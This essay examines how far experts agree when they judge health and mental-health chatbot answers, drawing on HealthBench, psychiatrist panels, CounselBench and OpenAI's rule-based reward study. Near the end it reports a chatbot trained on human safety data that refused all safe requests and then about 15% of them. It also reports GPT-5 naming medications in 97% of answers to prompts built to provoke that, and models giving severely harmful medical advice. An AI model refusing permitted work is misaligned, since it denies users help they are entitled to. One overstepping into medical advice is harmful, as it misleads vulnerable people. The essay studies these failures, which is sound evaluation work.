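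The researchers also recommend that developers publish agreement figures and disclose which expert perspectives shaped a system. Patients, carers and peer support workers may judge responses by different standards, so even a panel of psychiatrists who agreed with each other would represent only one group. The researchers further recommend measuring agreement on each scale separately and averaging scores only where agreement is adequate. None of their eight scales would qualify under their threshold of 0.40, including active listening, which they single out as one of the more reliable.

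Jafari and colleagues suggest that when experts disagree about a kind of response, the chatbot could behave more cautiously or pass the conversation to a person. But they caution that cutting off supportive conversations too readily may do most harm to people with little other access to care. A crisis hotline could give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. A general-purpose chatbot can't choose one approach in advance, because the next user may be casually exploring ways to cope or may be in immediate danger. The researchers leave open how a model could recognise which approach a conversation needs.

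## Large pools of physician judgements

One unusual member can change the result of a panel of three. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions, has a much larger pool of 186 physicians. They rated model-written responses rather than writing their own, marking each preset criterion as met or not met.

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed all 60,896 of these judgements to find out where disagreement comes from. They define a case as one response to one prompt, judged against one of 34 criteria, which gives 29,511 cases. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of them. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

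A split on 22.5% means a raw agreement of 77.5%, just above the 71% to 77% that OpenAI reported for its mental health clinicians. If we treat every case as a pair of raters, the correction for chance is

$$P_e = 0.77^2 + 0.23^2 = 0.646, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

A few cases had up to five physicians, and a group of five is more likely to include a disagreement than a group of two. Borgohain and Mariathas also estimated that about 22.0% of pairs disagreed, which gives a kappa of 0.38. So the physicians' kappa was roughly 0.37, in the lowest of the usual bands.

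### Where the variation comes from

Variance decomposition divides the variation in a set of labels among its possible sources. Each label is 1 for "met" or 0 for "not met". If some physicians pass more responses than their colleagues, part of the variation comes from differences between physicians. If nearly all physicians mark one criterion as met more often than another, part comes from differences between criteria. The remaining variation is called the residual.

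| Source | Share of variation | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | How lenient each physician is overall |
| Criterion | 15.8% | How often responses meet each criterion |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

Differences between physicians correspond to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of the physicians would pass between 69% and 82% of a typical mix of cases. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

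The residual includes real differences between responses as well as noise, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case itself. A good response and a bad one get different labels under the same criterion even when every physician agrees about both. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual only as noise, from physicians reacting differently to particular cases or judging differently from one day to the next.

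Kappa can roughly separate differences between responses from disagreement over particular cases. A kappa of 0.37 means that about 37% of the variation is common to both physicians who judge a case. The criterion accounts for at most 15.8 points of that, so at least 21 points are differences between responses that both physicians recognised. That leaves at most about 61 of the 81.8 points for disagreement over particular cases, which is still by far the largest source of variation.

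### What predicted disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for features that would predict which cases split the physicians:

| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Quality of the response | Physicians split most on borderline responses, and on only 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the prompt | 28.0% of cases split, against 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty |
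| Genuine medical uncertainty alone | 13.4%, against the same 13.2% |
| Criteria that call for a value judgement | Slightly more disagreement |
| Medical specialty of the prompt | No reliable difference between any two specialties |
| Physician judging within their own specialty | No detectable effect |
| Text embeddings (numbers that represent a text's meaning) | No better than chance |

The link between quality and disagreement is partly built into the measure of quality, which was the share of physicians' votes that a response passed. A share near half often comes from split votes. When the researchers left the case in question out of the calculation, quality still predicted disagreement but explained only 3.0% of the variation. This gives some support to the guess that clinicians would disagree less about a colleague's careful reply than about a model's borderline one.

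In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged prompts by whether more information would resolve the uncertainty or whether medicine has no firm answer. More surprisingly, missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds of a split by 2.55, while medical uncertainty left them almost unchanged (1.01). Perhaps physicians can agree that a response should admit the evidence is unsettled, but when facts are missing they imagine different patients, as Psychiatrist B suspected. The jobless man, for example, doesn't say whether he is alone tonight or has attempted suicide before.

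Borgohain and Mariathas infer that fuller context could reduce disagreement. The tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but the average effect could still be useful. If every case with missing or ambiguous information fell to the 13.2% rate, disagreement across the 8,526 tagged cases would drop from about 19% to 13%.

That estimate is optimistic because nobody supplied the missing facts and asked the physicians again. Vague prompts may also come with more contentious criteria. The physicians disagreed most (30.0%) on the group of criteria about seeking context and least (19.2%) on the group about hedging. If they disagreed about whether a response should have asked a question, adding the answer to the prompt would remove that disagreement without resolving when a response should ask.

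The finding that specialty made no difference is weaker than it looks, because a language model assigned specialties to the prompts and the researchers inferred each physician's specialty from the cases that person usually received. With two physicians per case, a disagreement is also nearly always one against one, so the data can't show which physician held the unusual view.

A developer can cheaply give the missing facts to the experts who write replacement responses, or tell them all to assume the same ones, such as that the user is an adult in the United States who is alone. But the chatbot won't know those facts when a real user writes, so the developer should leave some prompts incomplete and explain in the instructions when a response should ask for more information.

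### The clash with the psychiatrist panel

The HealthBench result seems to contradict that of Jafari and colleagues, whose three psychiatrists scored the same responses very differently. If a score of 3 or above on their boundaries scale counted as "met", Psychiatrist A would have passed nearly every response and Psychiatrist C at most 8%. The typical range among HealthBench physicians does not show a gap this large.

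Part of the contradiction arises because the 2.4% measures only overall leniency. A physician who is strict about disclaimers but lenient about everything else could look average. C was somewhat like this, giving the lowest scores for boundaries and empathy and the most favourable scores for harm. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, separates differences in severity, which shift all of a rater's scores, from interactions, which change how raters rank responses.

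Borgohain and Mariathas report one such interaction among their study's limitations. When they allowed each physician's leniency to vary by criterion, the criterion's share of the variation split in half. About 8% of the variation seems to depend on which physician applies which criterion, over three times the share for general leniency. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found a similar pattern in teaching. Experts' overall biases accounted for none of the variation in the error of their lesson ratings, but their biases on particular items or lesson segments accounted for 17.3%.

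General leniency and the interaction together account for about a tenth of the variation, the share assumed in the earlier example of ten psychologists with 200 replies each. For a single question, such as whether to give a hotline number, a tenth is a better starting point than 2.4%, though both figures come from ratings.

Even a tenth is far too little to produce the gap between A and C. The rest could come from the questions, the subject or the number of raters.

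### Narrow criteria and broad scales

On a five-point scale, each rater decides where a 2 ends and a 3 begins, and a rater who sets that line high will do so for every response. A yes-or-no criterion can reduce that freedom. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), the same six mental health clinicians answered both kinds of question about 151 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients. They agreed on 89.1% of comparisons for items on autonomy and boundaries, which are close to the subject that divided A and C. Agreement fell to 75.3% when they graded how severe the patient's risk was, and to 65.7% for suicide risk.

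These are raw figures, so chance may account for some of the gap. Judging how urgent someone's situation is may also be harder than judging a chatbot's conduct, whatever the format.

A yes-or-no format doesn't ensure agreement by itself. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored 449 days of model behaviour. Their alpha was 0.76 on a scale for how far the model had recognised the problem, but only 0.17, their lowest result, on a yes-or-no flag for referrals. HealthBench's physicians also judged yes-or-no criteria, and their kappa was only about 0.37. Three language models classified those criteria, and by majority vote about 70% called for a value judgement.

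Precise definitions might rescue a broad scale, but the best-known attempt in medicine doesn't settle this. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had 29 physicians rate 4,249 possible medical actions, such as ordering a urine test, on a scale that defined degrees of benefit and harm. They report 95.5% concordance on appropriate and inappropriate actions, but count ratings as concordant if they lie within two points of each other. By that rule, a 4 from A and a 2 from C would agree. (Two points matter less on a longer scale, and the original version of this one has nine.)

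If the wording of the question explains the disagreement, developers should replace phrases like "set appropriate boundaries" in writers' instructions with specific directions such as "say that you are an AI in the first reply". A and C could both follow that instruction, whether or not they agreed with it.

In a large dataset from law, scoring work against a list of requirements distinguished levels of intended quality less reliably than comparing two versions directly. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices from 51 lawyers, who judged legal work that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers picked the version with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time when choosing between two, but that version scored higher only 54.2% of the time when they used detailed criteria, counting ties as half.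 In about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, the two versions earned the same points.

The lawyers' choices seem to have reflected length as well as quality. Better versions tended to be longer, and in a follow-up with the lengths reversed, the researchers estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference above chance. Still, the result suggests that a checklist can miss much of what experts notice when they read a whole text. A checklist can ensure that every psychologist gives the jobless man a hotline number, but two replies that meet every item may differ greatly in how he would receive them.

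### Medicine, psychiatry and other professions

Psychiatry may have fewer settled answers than the rest of medicine. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) identified 610 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations as relevant to mental health in *HealthBench-Psych*. Repeating the variance decomposition on those conversations would show whether the physician accounts for more of the variance there. So far, the only evidence from HealthBench is the weak finding that no two specialties differed reliably.

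A comparison on similar scales gives the idea some support. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an ICC of 0.43 for clinicians who scored answers to general medical tasks on rating scales, against 0.27 for the three psychiatrists. (They set the 0.43 beside their own 2.4% as if both measured the same thing, but a high value of the first means that clinicians agree, and a high value of the second means that they differ.)

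But experts in mental health and counselling sometimes agree more closely. Spring Health's clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77 after training on a detailed rubric. In *PSI-Bench* (2026), 20 mental health professionals compared simulated patients and classified their messages, with kappas from 0.43 to 0.57. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.53 for four school counselling experts. Another group, who had rated counselling together for years, reached 0.77 to 0.85. Shared practice may affect agreement more than the field does, though a high ICC is also easier to reach when sessions vary more in quality.

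Experts in finance and insurance have reached high agreement. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two investment bankers checked the spreadsheets, slides and other files that AI agents had produced for 24 tasks. They judged 2,464 criteria as met or unmet, the same format as in HealthBench, and agreed 92.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. Of the final verdicts, 66.3% were "met". In *InsClaimBench* (2026), two pairs of insurance claims experts gave more than 10,000 pairs of true-or-false judgements on reference answers and reached kappas of 0.82 and 0.81.

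Many of the bankers' criteria concerned whether a figure matched its source or a formula gave the right result, which a second banker can check. Matters of taste and priority lead to disagreement in finance too. The expert graders in *FrontierFinance* (2026) seldom disagreed about whether numbers were correct, but they did disagree about whether a financial model was easy to verify and maintain. In law, Yang and colleagues asked lawyers which of two versions was better overall. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others only 66.2% of the time, although the lawyers usually saw different versions of the same quality levels.

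It is therefore useful to distinguish judgements that another expert can check from those that depend on priorities. Every profession makes both kinds. Instructions to a physician who writes about drug doses can name the reference to use and leave the rest to the physician. Instructions to a psychologist need to specify whether to ask about suicide before giving a phone number, or deliberately leave that open. In *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts agreed on standards for recurring requirements before they wrote criteria for individual questions. Developers could have experts agree on standards in the same way before writing responses, and record any points on which they failed to agree.

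### Many raters and three raters

On boundaries, A's and B's average scores were 0.28 points apart, while C's was more than 1.4 points below both. C's view may be rare in the profession, and in a pool of 186, one such person would have little effect on the results. No single lawyer had much effect either. When Yang and colleagues removed each one in turn, the share of choices that favoured the better version stayed between 66.1% and 67.5%.

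But larger panels in mental health can disagree just as much. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports 488 ratings in which 27 clinicians judged how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was in a single turn of a conversation. The ICC for one rater was 0.31, close to the psychiatrists' 0.27. The correlation between two clinicians' ratings was higher, at 0.41. A correlation ignores differences in strictness and this kind of ICC counts them, so as a rough estimate, the gap suggests that strictness made up about a quarter of the variation, ten times the figure for HealthBench. Having only three raters may explain why C's disclaimers had such a large effect, but not why strictness matters in mental health ratings at all.

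The type of question is the best supported of the three explanations, because agreement among the same people changes so much from one question to another. But none of these studies varied only one factor, so the size of each effect is unknown.

A large pool dilutes the influence of an unusual rater more reliably than that of an unusual writer. If C were one of ten writers, a tenth of the replacement responses might include a disclaimer because C insists on one. Detailed instructions would help only with habits the developer thought to mention, so some prompts would still need several writers.

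Some of the variation may come from physicians judging the same case differently on different days, not from differences in outlook. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how many of the disagreements came from such inconsistency. By contrast, *SciArena* (2025), which collected 20,832 votes on model answers to scientific questions, had experts judge some answers again after at least two weeks and found their preferences stable. A developer could check for inconsistency by asking writers to answer a few old prompts again without seeing their first replies. If a psychologist gives the jobless man a hotline number one time and leaves it out the next, instructions about clinical frameworks won't fix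 the difference, but a simple rule about hotline numbers might.

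## Blind comparisons of expert-written and model-written responses

Shared instructions can make experts' replies more alike, but that doesn't establish that experts should write them. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free ChatGPT users get, above those from older models and a separate group of physicians. The physicians who wrote answers had unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. The panel judged 3,500 responses to a set of representative health conversations, including responses from several generations of models. It considered accuracy, communication, completeness, how well each answer followed instructions, and how much it helped with a health decision.

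The panel also found that GPT-5.5 Instant was less likely than the physicians to miss a red flag (a sign that someone may need urgent care) or a needed referral. It asked for missing information more reliably and took more account of local healthcare. For these conversations, the physicians' answers were probably worse training data than the model's own, because a model fine-tuned on them would have learned their omissions too.

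The text of the announcement omits how many physicians wrote or judged answers, how long the answers were, and whether the panel knew which ones came from a model. Without these details, it is harder to judge how reliable the result is. The 3,500 responses include those of several models, so the physicians wrote only some of them.

### A test built from clinicians' own questions

Two months earlier, OpenAI had released HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with patients, paperwork or medical research. Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation, and some criteria deduct points for faults. An answer's score is its total points, after deductions, as a percentage of the positive points available, minus a penalty for length.

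The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. The same model scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version that can search the medical literature. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, about the same as the physicians, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored below them at 36.1.

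GPT-5.4's lead of 4.4 points over the physicians is uncertain. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested their own medical system on the same 525 conversations and estimated a standard error of about 2.3 points. They also found that their system scored about 6 points higher when it received the whole conversation instead of only the user's last message, but they could not find out which method OpenAI had used. That choice could change a score by more than GPT-5.4's lead over the physicians, but it is unlikely to explain the 15-point lead of the clinicians' version.

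The choice of conversations should, if anything, have helped the physicians. About a third came from red teaming, in which doctors looked for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times the rate of a random sample. However, the people asking were clinicians, who can use a dense technical answer that would not help a frightened patient.

The physicians' advantage had begun to disappear a year earlier. For the original HealthBench, OpenAI asked physicians to write answers alone or to improve its models' answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, unaided physicians scored lowest, but physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring the physicians'. Another news site, DHInsights, however,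 reports that physician-written answers beat those of the 2024 models. Both accounts can be true if DHInsights counts edited answers as physician-written, and in both, the physicians' advantage had gone by 2025.

### Therapists' answers and models' answers

OpenAI built both these tests and the models that won them, so a comparison by outsiders is useful. For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer anonymous users. The questions covered 20 topics, including depression, grief and domestic violence. For each question, they collected the therapist answer with the most votes and new answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

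They then recruited 100 mental health professionals in the United States through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and checked their credentials. Each professional rated the four answers to five questions, in random order, without being told that a model had written any of them. Every answer received five ratings, which makes 2,000 in total. The averages were as follows:

| Measure | Therapists | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 |
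|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.26 | 4.29 |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 3.37 | 2.76 | 4.22 |
| Fit to the user's situation (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.46 | 3.50 | 4.63 |
| Factual consistency (1 to 4) | 2.92 | 3.53 | 3.52 | 3.70 |
| Harmful or dismissive language (1 to 5, lower is better) | 2.56 | 1.78 | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| Ratings that flagged medical advice | 17% | 7% | 8% | 14% |

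The therapists came last on every measure. The CounselBench raters also agreed closely, with alphas from 0.72 to 0.83 on the five scales, compared with 0.147 for the three psychiatrists. This may be partly because the raters saw four very different answers side by side.

But the therapists' answers were informal forum posts from before 2022, not replacement responses. No one had commissioned or checked them, and the researchers selected them by forum votes. When raters gave a therapist's answer a low score, the most common problems were sweeping assumptions about the user and a dismissive or superficial tone. A psychologist who followed a developer's guidelines and had a colleague review the text might avoid both. The study shows that a clinician's licence doesn't guarantee a good written answer, but it didn't test carefully commissioned answers.

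The flags for medical advice are also hard to interpret. Raters were asked to flag guidance that only a licensed professional should give, such as naming a medication or recommending a therapy technique. The therapists were licensed, so advice that is appropriate from them may be inappropriate from a chatbot. Experts writing for a model therefore have to leave out some things they would rightly say to a patient.

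Li and colleagues also had several language models judge the same answers by the same criteria. These judges gave nearly every model-written answer top marks for factual consistency, and rated every source as free of harmful language even where the professionals had objected. Most of them identified none of the sentences that at least two professionals had marked as toxic or factually wrong. The researchers also note that every model judge rated Gemini above GPT-4 for overall quality, unlike the professionals. That is weaker evidence, because the professionals' averages for the two were only 0.02 points apart.

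Ten of the professionals then wrote 120 questions designed to provoke particular faults. GPT-5 hardly ever sounded judgemental or apathetic, but it recommended specific medications in 97% of its answers to the questions designed to provoke this, compared with 32% for GPT-4. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers, and a professional who checked 96 labels agreed with only 73% of them, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a newer model can be much warmer than an older one and also more likely to overstep, which a rating of overall quality could easily hide.

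### Length, chat and the wrong sample

HealthBench Professional deducts about 2.9 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 to try to offset the advantage of longer answers. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's results suggest that short answers still do worse despite this deduction. Among their system's answers, those under 2,000 characters scored worst, apparently because they left out facts that the criteria required.

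In their last revision, the two researchers cut the average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789. They estimated that this saved 4.7 points in penalties, but the score rose by only 1.1, so the shorter answers must have earned about 3.6 points less for content. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers instead of GPT-5.4, the same revision lowered the score by 1.9 points. Both researchers work for the company that sells the system, but this result does little to favor it. A physician who writes the three sentences they would say in a consultation would probably score poorly with either grader.

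Length may influence human raters too. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution* (Yong and Chua, 2024), 188 people, most of them health care workers, rated replies to complaints sent to a hospital. They strongly preferred GPT-4's replies, which averaged 238 words, to the hospital staff's, which averaged 76. Longer staff replies scored higher than shorter ones, but GPT-4's scored well at any length, so length alone doesn't explain the preference, although very short replies seem to be at a disadvantage.

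Length is a weaker explanation for the failures that OpenAI's panel counted. A physician's answer that doesn't mention that a symptom needs urgent care leaves out information the patient needs, even if the answer is pleasantly short.

OpenAI also cautioned in 2025 that doctors don't normally write chat replies to medical questions. In the newsletter *AI-Rx*, Patel makes a related criticism of the June 2026 result, arguing that it probably measured communication, not clinical reasoning. Both points may well be true, and they are good reasons not to conclude that GPT-5.5 Instant is a better doctor. They are a weaker defense of physicians' answers as training data, because a replacement response is a chat reply, and communication is much of what the model is supposed to learn from it. Practice and feedback might make physicians better at this kind of writing, but the comparisons don't test that.

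The choice of conversations in these comparisons matters more for replacement responses. A developer commissions a replacement when the model has already given a harmful answer, not for a typical health question, and a model that beats physicians on average can still give harmful answers often. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, cite newer results from the NOHARM test of medical advice. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave advice with the potential for severe harm 8.9% of the time, and the worst model did so 24.5% of the time.

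On those prompts, almost any expert would improve on the model's first answer. But the developer could also ask the same model again, tell it what was wrong, or use a stronger model. A useful comparison would therefore start with several hundred prompts that had produced harmful answers. Experts and current models would each write a new answer of about the same length, and other experts would rate the answers without knowing who wrote them. HealthBench Professional comes closest to this because it includes red teaming, but its users are clinicians. None of these studies shows whether a psychologist or a current model would write the better reply to someone like the jobless man, whose message might be about suicide.

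### Experts as judges and authors of rules

Developers may still need experts, even if experts now write weaker answers than models do. Physicians judged GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to be better, physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench Professional, and mental health professionals noticed the medical advice in Llama 3.3's otherwise popular answers. People can recognise a good answer that they could not have written, as Meta's researchers argued when they moved from written answers to comparisons.

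Models have been less reliable as judges. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how medical AI neglects the results of real treatments, re-examined 5,105 HealthBench cases in which two physicians and GPT-4.1 had judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. Both physicians found an error in 451 cases, but GPT-4.1 judged 246 of those answers (55%) to be error-free. Yet by OpenAI's measure, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, partly because the physicians split on a quarter of the cases. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may be better judges. In CounselBench, GPT-5 was the only judge whose ranking of the answers resembled the professionals'.

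Kaul and Khurshid interpret these figures differently. Nobody checked the answers against anything but opinion, so the physicians could be wrong even where they agree. GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 100%, depending on who was right in the disputed cases. This is a fair criticism of agreement as a measure, but when two physicians separately find an error in the same answer, a developer has good reason to look at it again. In more than half of those cases, a developer relying on GPT-4.1 would not have looked.

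They also checked the rules that experts write. A language model compared all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines and similar documents, and the researchers inspected the results:

| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A guideline supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline doesn't mention it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline says that evidence or consensus is lacking | 9 |
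| The criterion isn't clinical (for example, it concerns format or asking for context) | 150 |

Guidelines supported 89% of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28, or just under 3%. The researchers allowed for an error rate of up to 3% in the check, which lowers the supported share to 86%. An error rate of 3% would be about 30 criteria, so some of the 28 contradictions may not be real. In others, the physician may be right and the guideline out of date.

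Physicians' rules therefore agree well with an outside standard, but no one has shown the same for their written answers. Kaul and Khurshid are less positive about this result. They cite studies in which real treatment follows guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time, and they suspect that physicians who are asked for criteria rely on the official documents instead of their own experience. If so, a model with access to the guidelines could draft many of the clinical criteria, and experts would add most by deciding which ones matter in a given conversation. Experts would still have to write the rules that no guideline covers, including when a chatbot should ask for more information, the subject on which HealthBench's physicians disagreed most.

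Expert judges have weaknesses too. The lawyers in JudgmentBench seem to have preferred longer documents partly for their length, and a physician who reads a fluent, well-organised answer may not check every figure in it. A developer who replaces expert writers with expert judges still needs to measure how often the judges miss problems.

### Editing a model's draft

If models write better and experts notice more, one compromise is to have experts correct a model's draft. In *Editing with AI* (2025), Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues tested this with nine eye surgeons at a hospital group in India. The surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a draft by GPT-4o, or telling GPT-4o how to change its draft. Other surgeons in the study then rated the answers without knowing how each was produced.

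Raters considered the answers from both methods that started with a draft more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. Fourteen of the 144 answers written from scratch received harmful ratings, compared with seven of the edited ones and five of those revised by instruction. One of the worst told patients that they didn't need complete bed rest and could resume their daily activities, without mentioning any precautions.

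The surgeons were unpaid and spent less than a minute on a typical answer, so their writing was hardly their best work. Answers written from scratch averaged only 90 characters, against 335 for the edited ones. The comparison is also weaker evidence about editing than it seems, because the surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit. The other 110 "edited" answers were GPT-4o drafts that a surgeon approved unchanged. A developer who used all 144 as expert responses in a training set would mostly be training on another model's text.

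The corrections the surgeons did make could be important. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during the operation, and a surgeon changed this to say that some steps use needles. Another surgeon objected to a draft that required six hours of fasting, which is unnecessary under local anaesthetic. The surgeons also replaced dollars with rupees and used procedure names that local patients would know.

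Other changes depended more on the surgeons' own ideas of a good answer. They almost always removed closing lines such as "consult your doctor", which Psychiatrist C might well have added. They also shortened the drafts from an average of 356 characters to 264, because they thought patients want a direct answer. On a test like HealthBench, such deletions can only lower the score for completeness. This may be one reason physicians' edits stopped raising scores in 2025. Another, simpler reason may be that the newer drafts had fewer faults to correct.

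A third possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to what one sees first. One surgeon would have advised waiting two weeks before washing the hair, but left the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". Another said that the drafts could change how doctors think. Anchoring is hard to detect in the finished text, because the text is the same whether an expert accepts a draft after careful thought or barely reads it.

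Editing the same draft can also make experts appear to agree when they don't. If ten surgeons edit a draft and all leave "one week" unchanged, the developer will see ten experts giving the same advice, even if half of them tell their own patients to wait two weeks. The surgeons noticed this effect, and some welcomed it because a hospital may want every patient to hear the same thing. But a developer who wants to know whether a text can serve as ground truth would learn more from what each surgeon writes before seeing a draft.

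One way to limit anchoring is to have a psychologist note what a reply to the jobless man must do before seeing any draft. For example, it must ask directly about suicide and avoid advising him to keep his secret. The model would then write the reply, and the psychologist would check it against the notes. The developer could also plant errors in some drafts, such as a hotline number for the wrong country, and record how many the experts catch.

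## Training experiments on what a model takes from its annotators

Planted errors can reveal an expert who reads drafts too quickly, but not a habit that everyone on a project shares. For example, if the psychologists, reviewers and developer all live in the United States, they may not notice that every reply gives an American phone number. Researchers can see such habits more easily by training one model on these people's work and another on different data, then comparing the two.

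Several teams have made comparisons like this with safety data. The results support some worries about bias much better than others:

| Possible bias | Best evidence that a model takes it on | Who or what supplied the data |
|---|---|---|
| Excess caution | Shown in trained models | Annotators; a language model |
| Gaps in the written instructions | Shown in a trained model | Annotators |
| Raters' social and political background | Shown in trained models, as small differences | Survey participants |
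| Judgemental tone | Seen in training examples, not measured in a trained model | A language model |
| Assumptions about place | Seen in annotators' rankings only | Annotators |
| Professional framework | Inferred | One counsellor, imitated by a language model |

Most of the people in these experiments were general annotators or survey participants, and they mainly rated or ranked responses. None of the evidence comes from replacement responses written by experts, so applying any row to expert writers means inferring from what models learned from other people's work.

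### From yes-or-no statements to a reward

The most detailed comparison is OpenAI's 2024 study of rule-based rewards. Mu and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot about the size of GPT-4, all on the same helpfulness data. One was trained without safety data, one with safety data from human annotators, and one with a rule-based reward.

For the human version, annotators worked through several thousand prompts. Some asked for harmful content, and others were harmless but sounded risky. For each prompt, the annotators had a model generate four answers and rated each from 1 to 7. They also supplied an ideal answer, which they could copy from a model or write themselves. The ideal answers were used for supervised fine-tuning and the ratings to train the reward model. The annotators had labelled similar prompts for several months, but Mu and colleagues don't describe them as subject matter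 experts.

The rules are built from propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user's request or values, or complies with at least part of the request. The researchers decide which combinations are good for each kind of prompt. For example, the ideal answer to a request for malware is a short apology and a refusal, but refusing to summarise a historical event is a fault.

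During training, a second language model, the grader, reads each answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The training program multiplies these probabilities by weights and adds the result to the score from the ordinary reward model:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\phi_i$ is the probability that proposition $i$ is true, and $w_i$ is its weight. (The full method also gives weights to a few broader categories, such as "ideal", which combine several propositions.)

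Suppose there are only two propositions. "The reply acknowledges the user's emotional state" has a weight of 2, and "the reply is judgemental" has a weight of −3. The grader gives these propositions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for a kind reply to the jobless man, and 0.9 and 0.8 for a scolding one. The rules therefore add 1.5 to the kind reply's score and subtract 0.6 from the scolding one's. If the ordinary reward model had given the scolding reply 1.5 and the kind reply 0.5, perhaps because the scolding one offered more practical advice, the totals would now be 2.0 for the kind reply and 0.9 for the scolding one.

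A fitting program chooses the weights. For each prompt, a model writes one ideal answer, two flawed ones and one that contains forbidden content. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the following loss for every pair in which answer $a$ should rank above answer $b$:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R(x,b) - R(x,a)\bigr)$$

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. In the example, the kind reply leads by 1.1, so the loss is zero. Without the rules, it trailed by 1 and the loss was 2.

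This method needs little human labelling. The researchers wrote the propositions and labelled 518 answers by hand, marking which propositions were true of each. Of these answers, 268 were to prompts that called for a normal reply, 132 were to prompts that called for a refusal, and 118 were to prompts about self-harm that called for a gentler refusal. The researchers used the labels to improve the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. The largest grader had an average accuracy of about 94% and the smallest 44%, so the method depends on a capable grader.

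### A model that refused everything

Members of the research team then judged the three chatbots' answers without knowing which one had written them:

| Safety data | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human annotators | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages $a$ and $b$ as $2ab/(a+b)$, so a model that does badly on either gets a low score. The chatbot trained on the human data scored lower than the one trained without safety data, because it refused about 15% of safe requests.

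That ranking depends on the test. Mu and colleagues also gave the chatbots 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. By OpenAI's measure, the helpfulness-only chatbot produced unsafe content 31% of the time, the one trained with rules 4%, and the one trained on human data 0.2%. A classifier from Meta gave 14%, 5% and 1%. The F1 score therefore makes the helpfulness-only chatbot look better than it was. The 1.3-point F1 gap between that chatbot and the one trained with rules could also be due to chance, given standard errors of 0.8 and 0.7.

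The evidence for excess caution is stronger. The human-data chatbot in the table was the second attempt, because the first had refused every safe request in the evaluation. The researchers traced this to their instructions, which had asked annotators for a varied set of answers to each prompt but hadn't specified how many sets for safe prompts should include a bad refusal, and only about a third did. Across the whole dataset, refusals therefore appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones, and the reward model scored a needless refusal almost as high as a helpful answer. This happened even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

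To fix this, the researchers replaced one of the poorer answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The bias came from a gap in the annotators' instructions that nobody noticed until training had finished. The annotators hadn't ignored the instructions, and nothing suggests that they were unusually cautious.

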